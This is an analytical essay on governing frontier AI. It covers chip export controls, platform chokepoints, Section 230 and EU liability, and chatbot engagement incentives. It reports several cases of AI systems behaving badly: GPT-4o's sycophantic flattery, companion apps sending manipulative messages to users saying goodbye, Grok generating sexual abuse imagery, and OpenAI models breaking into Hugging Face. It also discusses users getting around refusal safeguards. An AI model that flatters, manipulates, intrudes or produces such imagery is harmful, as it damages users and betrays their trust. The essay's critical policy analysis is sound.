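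The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March accepts periodic audits at the buyer's site as an alternative to this method (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections on a predictable schedule give owners time to move the evidence. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which Rehman considers far too long.

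Nvidia has started tracking chips before any law requires it to. It now requires certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to the technology analyst Patience. That is a small share of the millions of chips Nvidia sells each year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

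Checks on cloud customers address what location tracking misses. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies do the same for foreign customers and report large training runs. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November 2026 rule requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls the companies they serve. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot stay below the limit by dividing its work among them.

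These checks depend on the intermediaries, because Nvidia often does not know who uses its chips. When asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang told the committee that "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A shell company with a false owner could pass a careless check, so a cloud provider also needs to notice when a small firm suddenly rents thousands of chips.

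### What chip controls miss

Training methods are becoming more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months.

DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, matched leading American models on several benchmarks, although its training compute was only a third of the EU's threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so only those count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules.

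Better methods weaken compute thresholds more than they weaken export controls. A company with ten times as many chips can use the same methods, so the controls can still keep a rival behind. But being ahead offers little protection if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a pathogen, because the rival will reach that level later. Some specialised models, such as those for biology, may also be dangerous despite needing little compute.

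Smugglers also get chips past the controls. Huang told senators he believed that after Nvidia sold chips to computer manufacturers, smugglers were taking the computers into China. Investigators are examining Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that reportedly bought $12 billion of chips, some of which may have gone to China. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Mollman and Feldman report.

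The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s could fill eight clusters of 16,000 if buyers could bring them together and maintain them without Nvidia's support. The wide range shows how little the authorities know about where chips go after the first sale.

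China is also building its own supply chain, and the controls give its government and companies more reason to. SMIC has 5.4 per cent of contract manufacturing, nearly as much as Samsung, but most of its output is not advanced AI chips, and it has no extreme ultraviolet machines. In memory, China's CXMT had 9 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Counterpoint Research. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to come under more pressure as rivals ship the newest high-bandwidth memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. ASML's position therefore gives governments control for now, but probably not permanently.

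Training thresholds also do not count the computation used to run a model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it uses about 100 times as much computation as it would for the answer alone, and on hard problems the answer is often much better. A model can therefore become more capable after training without getting closer to the legal threshold. Export controls still have some effect, because reasoning at length for many users takes many chips. The November 2026 rule counts the computing power a data centre provides, whether customers use it to train models or to run them.

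Chip controls are least effective once a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. One such model took 16,000 H100s to train, but at four bits per parameter it occupies 200 gigabytes, so someone who downloads the weights can fit it in the memory of three H100s and run it. Thieves can also copy weights that a developer meant to keep secret. Chip controls are therefore most useful before a developer trains or publishes a model.

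### Chokepoints in social media

No government could have rationed the hardware behind social media. Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 on a server that cost $85 a month to rent. But a large platform needs to reach phones, store its data and collect money, and it depends on a few other companies for each.

After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. The three companies acted over about three days, saying that Parler had failed to deal with posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. Apple readmitted it in May 2021, after it agreed to stricter moderation on iPhones, and Google readmitted it in 2022.

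So these companies could enforce a content rule faster than any regulator. They also acted on their own judgement, and Parler had little recourse. A federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service.

From April 2021, Apple required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many users refused. Meta used this tracking to target adverts and measure whether they worked, and it estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, roughly 8 per cent of its 2021 revenue. No American privacy law had affected Meta as much. But Apple sells adverts too, and in 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million for the way it had introduced the change. A private company that controls a chokepoint can use it to protect users and weaken a competitor at the same time.

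Payment firms have the most power over sites that charge their users. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of child abuse and rape. Within days, Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified accounts. Cutting off card payments would have worked less well against Facebook, which doesn't charge users and can collect from large advertisers by bank transfer.

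Governments could use these chokepoints by law, as Congress did with TikTok in 2024. The law prohibited app stores from distributing or updating TikTok, and hosting companies from supporting it, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it within about nine months. An app store or host that disobeyed faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each user who got access as a result. The law did not forbid anyone to use the app. Because the penalties applied to American companies that prosecutors could easily reach, enforcement did not depend on ByteDance's cooperation.

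The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States the next day, just before the deadline, and returned within hours because President-elect Trump promised not to enforce the law immediately. Apple and Google waited until February to restore the app. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a deal in January 2026 moved the American service into a new company in which ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The threat of enforcement was strong enough to shut down the service, but its effect depended on the president's willingness to enforce the law.

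The claim that social media had no point of control like chips is therefore true only of development. App stores and hosts could decide whether a platform reached Americans, and on what terms, but they could not stop ByteDance from writing better recommendation software or offering it elsewhere. This limit mattered less for social media than it does for frontier AI, because blocking a platform's distribution prevents most of its harm.

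Controls on chips can take effect before a frontier model gains its abilities. App store controls may come too late, because a model can do harm during testing, with no app store involved. However, almost any government can order an app store to remove an app within its borders, while only a few can use chip controls directly, mainly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

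The point of control should depend on the harm. A companion chatbot that keeps teenagers awake can run on a model far below every compute threshold, and export controls on chips will not make it safer. App stores could require the chatbot to check users' ages. Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require the stores themselves to verify ages, although a federal judge blocked the Texas law before it took effect.

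## Who answers for what a system says or does

Controls on chips and app stores can keep a product away from the public. If the product is released and harms someone, liability law determines who pays. American platforms have avoided most of this liability since 1996 because their users wrote the posts. AI developers have a weaker claim to the same protection because their models write the text, and the protection doesn't apply when an agent breaks into a computer.

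### The three conditions of Section 230

The core sentence of Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains how courts apply this sentence, which contains three conditions.

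| Condition | A post that a platform ranks | A paragraph that a model writes |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs an online service | Met | Met by a chatbot on the developer's servers, but perhaps not by a model on the user's own laptop |
| The claim treats the company as publisher or speaker | Met if the claim is about the words of the post, but often not if it is about the product's design | Met by most defamation claims, but often not by claims about design |
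| Someone else provided the information | Met for the post, disputed for the ranking | Probably not met, unless the model repeats a source |

If a Facebook user falsely writes that a dentist was convicted of fraud, the dentist can sue the user but not Facebook, however many people saw the post. If a chatbot invents the same conviction, no user wrote the claim, so giving the developer immunity could leave the dentist with nobody to sue.

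Most disputes are about the third condition. The statute's definition of a provider of information, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A broad reading would cover a website that corrects a spelling mistake. Many courts therefore ask whether the company made a "material contribution" to whatever makes the content unlawful.

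A federal appeals court protected Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, from liability for discriminatory comments that users wrote in an open text box. The court did not protect search tools that the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. In another case, a man complained that a Google search result wrongly linked him to indecency with a child. Google had removed spaces and changed the font in other people's text, but it kept its protection because those changes did not create the alleged falsehood. Accusearch, which paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them, lost its protection because it had arranged the illegal disclosure, even though it had not written the records.

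### When ranking counts as the platform's own speech

Users write the posts in a feed, but the platform chooses who sees them. The federal appeals court in New York held that matching content to users by objective factors that apply to every post does not make Facebook a developer of that content.

In 2024 the appeals court in Philadelphia took a different view in Anderson v. TikTok. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's feed recommended a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The judges held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not prevent her mother from suing over it. They suggested the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself, and sent the case back to the trial court.

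The judges relied on Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court had decided eight weeks earlier. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, but a majority said that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers how a platform selects and arranges other people's posts. The majority left open whether this includes feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The Philadelphia judges reasoned that if a ranking is TikTok's speech, TikTok cannot attribute it to someone else.

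That reasoning is open to challenge. A newspaper editor who chooses which letters to print expresses a view, but readers still wrote the letters, and choosing what to print is part of what publishers do. In 2025 another appeals court protected Facebook in a suit claiming that its ranking had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The Supreme Court left the question undecided in a 2023 case about YouTube, so for now the result depends partly on where the plaintiff sues.

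Section 230 protection may also come later in a case than it used to. In August 2026, in California v. Meta, the appeals court for the western states ruled that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it that protection. According to Techdirt, a technology blog, the judges treated the law as a defence against liability, not as immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will have to pay for long cases they should eventually win, and may delete lawful posts to avoid such cases. The delay also gives plaintiffs a better chance of reaching discovery, which is how the states obtained Meta's internal research.

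### Text that a model writes

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it should not protect chatbots, according to the Brown Political Review. Reason's *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI* quotes Cox explaining that a service loses immunity if it contributes to creating or developing the content. Judges do not have to follow what legislators say about a law decades later, but the wording of the statute supports Cox and Wyden.

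The opposing argument is that the service cannot be the speaker, because a chatbot writes only when a user prompts it and learnt from text that other people wrote. One writer reaches this conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026), a summary of recent scholarship. Two trial courts have accepted similar reasoning for the search terms that Google and others suggest automatically. But a journalist's article is still the journalist's own, even though journalists also learn from other people's writing and work on request.

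Search answers are harder to classify because one answer can mix quotation, paraphrase and invention. If the answer quotes a defamatory article word for word, the case about Google's altered font suggests that the company is protected. If it accurately paraphrases the article, judges could decide either way, because the model wrote the sentence but the accusation came from the article. One plaintiff alleged that Microsoft's Bing combined facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Neither source contains the falsehood in such a case, so it is hard to deny that the model contributed to it.

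A federal court in northern California has drawn a similar distinction, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. It found that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, but that Meta might lose protection if it used such tools to improve or revise adverts.

Liability is harder to assign when a user tricks a model into producing something illegal. A lawyer quoted by Reason thinks it would be hard to justify holding a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests that courts might treat the model and the user as joint creators, a status with no clear precedent.

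The main defamation suits have depended more on ordinary defamation law than on Section 230. In 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concludes that strong safeguards and clear warnings may defeat such suits. If so, a victim might get nothing from the developer even if someone less careful than the journalist repeats a false statement and it does real damage.

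Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his suit against Google. He alleges that its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed on ordinary defamation principles and left the new questions about AI for later, Claims Journal reports. Starbuck had earlier dropped a similar suit against Meta.

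### Suing over the product

A plaintiff can avoid Section 230 by suing over how a product works rather than what someone published on it. An appeals court accepted this approach in Lemmon v. Snap in 2021. Snapchat let users display their speed on a photograph or video. A car carrying three young men crashed at high speed soon after one of them opened the feature, and the parents of two sued. The judges let the case proceed because Snap could have redesigned the feature without altering or removing anything its users posted.

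The lawyers who won the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google also focused on design. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* describes a ruling that allowed a similar suit by that state over Instagram. Meta has asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Meta has a point, since people wouldn't scroll for hours if the posts were empty, but it could change its notifications or endless scrolling without deleting any posts.

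Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google tested the design argument on a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, and she alleged that the product was defective. In May 2025 the judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She allowed product claims about defects in the app, as distinct from the ideas it expressed. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, by the plaintiffs' firm AWKO Law, overstates the ruling when it says the judge entirely rejected the company's free-speech defence.

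The companies settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. They also settled similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT in a way that encouraged dependence and failed to protect a user in danger. OpenAI denies causing the death and says Adam broke its terms of use.

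The distinction between design and speech is less clear for a chatbot than for Snapchat's speed display. In 1991 an American appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for an encyclopedia of mushrooms, although two readers needed liver transplants after relying on it. The judges did not consider a book's ideas a product. A chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms resembles that book. A chatbot that lacks age checks, or keeps a suicidal teenager talking instead of directing him to help, looks more like a defective product. But most of a chatbot's design consists of training it to choose some words over others, so many suits will involve both design and speech.

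A developer that invokes both Section 230 and the First Amendment can also end up making conflicting arguments. To use Section 230, it must show that someone else provided the text, but the usual free-speech defence is stronger if the text is the developer's own expression. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

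European law also distinguishes between hosting content and producing it. Search engines and many platforms are usually liable for other people's content only if they know it is illegal and fail to act (SKW Schwarz, *KI Flash*, 2026). In May 2026 a Munich court refused to apply this rule to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Techdirt reports that the overviews had linked two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies, and had made connections found in none of the linked sources. Google asked for the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts, according to PPC Land, but the court decided that the summaries were Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the injunction notable mainly for its theory of direct liability. Google said it would appeal.

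The Act also imposes duties that apply before anyone proves that a particular statement is illegal. ChatGPT is subject to the strictest of them because it has been designated a very large search engine. OpenAI reported that its search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*), three and a half times the threshold for designation. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and effects on elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

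It is less clear how far these duties cover ordinary conversation. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when they discuss whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the duties could cover such discussions too, because OpenAI must assess systems related to its search engine and the chat function may count as one.

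The Commission could have tried to designate ChatGPT as a platform instead. But under the Act a platform hosts information that its users provide, so that designation would have implied that ChatGPT's answers come from its users. OpenAI could then have claimed a host's protection from liability. The designation would not have decided any particular lawsuit, and the Munich ruling suggests that courts would have been sceptical of such a claim, but the Commission had good reason not to strengthen it.

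The EU's AI Act does apply to the model behind the conversation, but the guidance on its rules for the largest models focuses on weapons, autonomous hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Politico that the guidance paid less attention to fundamental rights. A teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot could therefore go unprotected by either law.

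### Grok on X

X had built the AI model Grok into its platform so that users could call on it in public replies. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, and it often did. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, researchers and journalists estimated that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, or more than two per second. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok also generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

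Users supplied the photographs and instructions, Grok made the images, and X distributed them. An ordinary platform can say that it did not create what its users uploaded. That defence is hard to use here because Grok created the images and its developer, xAI, had owned X since 2025. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California in a case that could test the limits of Section 230, according to Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026). Much of the other American litigation has so far been about where the cases should be heard. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wants to move a proposed class action from San José to Texas, and a New York judge has already sent another case to Texas.

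The EU could act without first deciding who created the images. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X also had a duty to send the Commission a risk report before introducing any function with a critical effect on those risks.

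X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The duty to assess risks could have covered the danger in advance, but it failed because X chose what to assess and nobody corrected that choice in time. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, the day after an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help much if officials do not enforce the existing rules.

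### Removing posts and training refusals

Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford, makes the best-known case for treating generative AI and social media alike. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel 2024, later at ICML 2025) compares 21 features of the two technologies and finds that twelve are the same. For example, both record what users do, learn their preferences, hide how they make decisions and moderate content. One of the nine differences is that a chatbot converses with the user, whereas a platform connects users to one another. Appel argues that for regulation these are mostly differences of degree, so lessons from social media about transparency, political bias and young users should carry over.

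This argument is convincing for some rules. For example, an outside auditor can check a chatbot for political bias much as they would check a feed. But the number of shared features is a poor guide to liability, where one difference can decide the case. If the chatbot is the conversation partner, its developer, not another user, probably provided the words. Appel accepts that liability was unsettled and that the comparison is imperfect.

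Moderation also works differently. A platform usually acts after a post appears. Software or another user flags it, a moderator or a program compares it with the rules, and the platform may remove it. The author can see that the post is gone, and under the Digital Services Act the platform must usually give a reason.

A developer tries to prevent harmful text from appearing. It collects examples of dangerous requests, has people or another model rate possible answers, and adjusts the model's weights to make refusals more likely. Many developers also run separate filters that check the request and the answer. The model may refuse a request without explanation, or leave something out without the user noticing. The developer also cannot change one refusal in isolation, because the same training affects the model's answers to similar requests. For example, a model trained to refuse questions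 about poisons may also refuse to help a worried parent.

When a model refuses a harmful request, it spares victims the time a post would be online before removal, but refusal is never certain. If a model refuses 99.9 per cent of requests for sexualised images of real people, 10,000 out of 10 million such requests still succeed. If one person tries 1,000 different wordings, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent. A service that combines a model with a platform therefore needs to both refuse harmful requests and remove harmful posts.

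*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content, mostly by extending existing rules to it or asking for labels. Those measures deal with material that users upload, but they do little about images made by the platform's own model, which need safeguards in the model itself.

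### When there is nothing to take down

Appel confines the comparison to content. Some of the most serious harms from frontier AI involve no content that anyone could moderate.

An agent can run commands, spend money and change files. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the harm came from what they did, and Section 230 is no defence to a claim about an intrusion. It is less clear who is liable. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, accesses a computer. Techdirt points out that the hard part is working out which person. The law generally requires intentional access without permission, and a tester who believed a model was in a sealed environment did not intend to enter anyone else's system. A victim could instead sue for negligence, which requires no such intent, but would have to prove that the company failed to take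 reasonable care and that this caused the damage.

The content rules work for published model weights only until people download them. A website that hosts the weights can delete its own file, but it can't delete the downloaded copies, which people can retrain to stop refusing harmful requests. If someone uses the model in an attack, a court would have to decide whether the developer shares the blame for publishing it.

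If a thief steals a model's weights, the developer did not choose to release them, so its liability would probably depend on its security. Courts often do not hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless the company should have foreseen the danger. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that theft was unforeseeable, since several safety frameworks include plans to prevent it.

Product liability has worked comparatively well against chatbots, but it may not cover a model that stays inside the company. In the United States, it mainly covers companies that sell or distribute a product. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, including AI, but they too depend on a company supplying the product to others, which a developer doesn't do if it uses a model only for its own research. Outsiders harmed by the model could still sue for negligence, but only if they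 know what happened, and most of the organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing. Duties to secure weights and report serious accidents would help in such cases, and a court could enforce them without deciding whether a model's output is speech.

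## Chatbots, attention and advertising

Consumer chatbots are the form of frontier AI that most resembles social media, especially companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, which offer users a simulated friend or partner. Critics fear that chatbots will harm some users through the same process that social media platforms did. The evidence for chatbots is much stronger at some steps of that process than at others.

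| Step | Evidence for chatbots |
|---|---|
| The company earns more when people use the product more | Documented for adverts, weaker for subscriptions and business sales |
| The company measures use | Documented |
| The company tunes the product on those measures | Documented for users' approval, mostly inferred for time spent |
| The tuned product harms some users | Individual cases and correlations, but little experimental proof |

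### Who pays for ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By late October the adverts had reached 89 countries, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the advertising service, up from 20,000 in late August.

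Adverts are still a small part of OpenAI's business. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion a year just after Cyber Monday, a peak for online shopping. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), so adverts made up 4 to 6 per cent of it. Meta, by comparison, earns nearly all its revenue from adverts. Business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter (Blake, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, 2026). A bank that pays for a programming tool wants the work finished and gains nothing if its staff chat for longer.

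How much a company gains from longer conversations depends on who pays:

profit from a user = subscription fees + n × (a − c)

Here n is the number of messages, a is the advert income per message, and c is the cost of answering one. If a subscriber sees no adverts, each extra message loses the company money unless it makes the subscriber more likely to renew. A free user who sees no adverts brings in no direct income. With adverts, the company profits from every extra message once a is greater than c. Suppose a message earns 0.1 cents and costs 0.2 cents to answer, so the company loses 0.1 cents each time. If the cost falls tenfold, as the price of a given level of AI performance did in about two years, the company gains 0.08 cents each time. The incentive to keep free users talking could therefore grow even if adverts never earn more per message.

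The kind of advert matters too. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a language model to work out over several turns what a user wants, then runs an auction to choose an advert. This is closer to advertising on a search engine than in a feed. Someone who spends three minutes comparing washing machines is probably worth more to advertisers than someone who talks about loneliness for three hours.

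Sanders and Schneier predicted that users would struggle to tell a good answer from a paid one. For now, ChatGPT's adverts are selected by a separate system from the one that writes its answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Before the adverts launched, OpenAI promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent and not to show adverts to users it believed were under 18. These promises are voluntary, and they will be harder to keep if adverts become a large part of OpenAI's income.

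Companion apps have a stronger reason to encourage attachment, because companionship is their main product. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the number of active apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025. The paper examined five popular ones and found features borrowed from games, along with many dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make.

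### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI published a detailed explanation a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several signals with different weights, much like the scores platforms use to rank posts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

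A small example shows how such a signal can change a model's behaviour. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins once w is greater than one third, even if nobody intended to produce a flatterer. OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

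OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The company tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to launch. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release.

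This is good evidence that OpenAI trained a chatbot on users' approval and that the result was bad for some of them. It is weaker evidence about engagement optimisation in the usual sense, because a thumbs-up records what people like, and people often spend hours on things they do not like. But OpenAI also considered usage patterns when deciding whether to release a model. If a company repeatedly chooses the version that people use most, its product will gradually become better at holding their attention, even if the company never trains a model on time spent.

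OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished in about a day. That was much faster than any comparable change at Facebook, partly because users could see the flattery and posted examples of it. Removing a model that people have grown attached to is harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers.

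Companion apps provide more direct evidence of design that prolongs use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major apps sent manipulative messages to users who said goodbye. The messages made users feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something, or pretended to hold them back physically. They significantly increased engagement among members of the general public. The audit does not establish that the companies trained their chatbots to do this, since a model could learn clinging farewells from fiction. But the sixth app did not send such messages, so companion chatbots can be built without them.

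### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments on emotional reliance, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

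People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people, and depended more on the chatbot. This was a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how long each person used it. Lonely people may have talked for longer, although the analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start.

The random assignment does show that design affects use. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, 42 per cent longer than those assigned text. Among people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But, like the screen-time studies that Twenge criticised, this comparison leaves out any harm the voice does by making people use the chatbot for longer.

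OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that people who were highly dependent after the first week improved more with the engaging voice than with text, so a warmer chatbot may help some of the people who seem most at risk.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one. The average participant was 40 years old and used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required. Even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence about teenagers who spend hours a day with a simulated partner.

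Such users may be a small share of the total but still a large number of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million people.

### Companion apps and teenagers

Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship depend on what the survey asks. Huamani and Ortutay report that the Pew Research Center found 64 per cent of American teenagers had used a chatbot and about 12 per cent had sought emotional support or advice from one. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's media, in which more than 70 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion and about half did so regularly.

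*Living with AI Companions* (2026), one of the longest studies so far, followed Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing at the second survey, apparently because they spent less time with other people. Critics fear this kind of displacement, and a year is long enough for it to develop. But people with fewer friends may also have had more reason to stay with a chatbot. The result could also be misleading if the 63 per cent who did not return for the second survey were happier or unhappier than those who did.

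A small randomised trial was more reassuring. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on their social lives. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. However, an effect must be about 0.4 standard deviations or larger for a trial of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The benefit of leaving Facebook in Allcott's larger experiment was 0.06 standard deviations, and this trial would almost certainly have missed an effect that small.

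Evidence specific to teenagers is mostly descriptive. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions about teenagers and companion chatbots and sorted them into 53 topics. People described comfort and a chance to explore their identity, but also dependence, withdrawal from friends and trouble with schoolwork. Forum posts can reveal what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are, because people who are struggling may be more likely to post.

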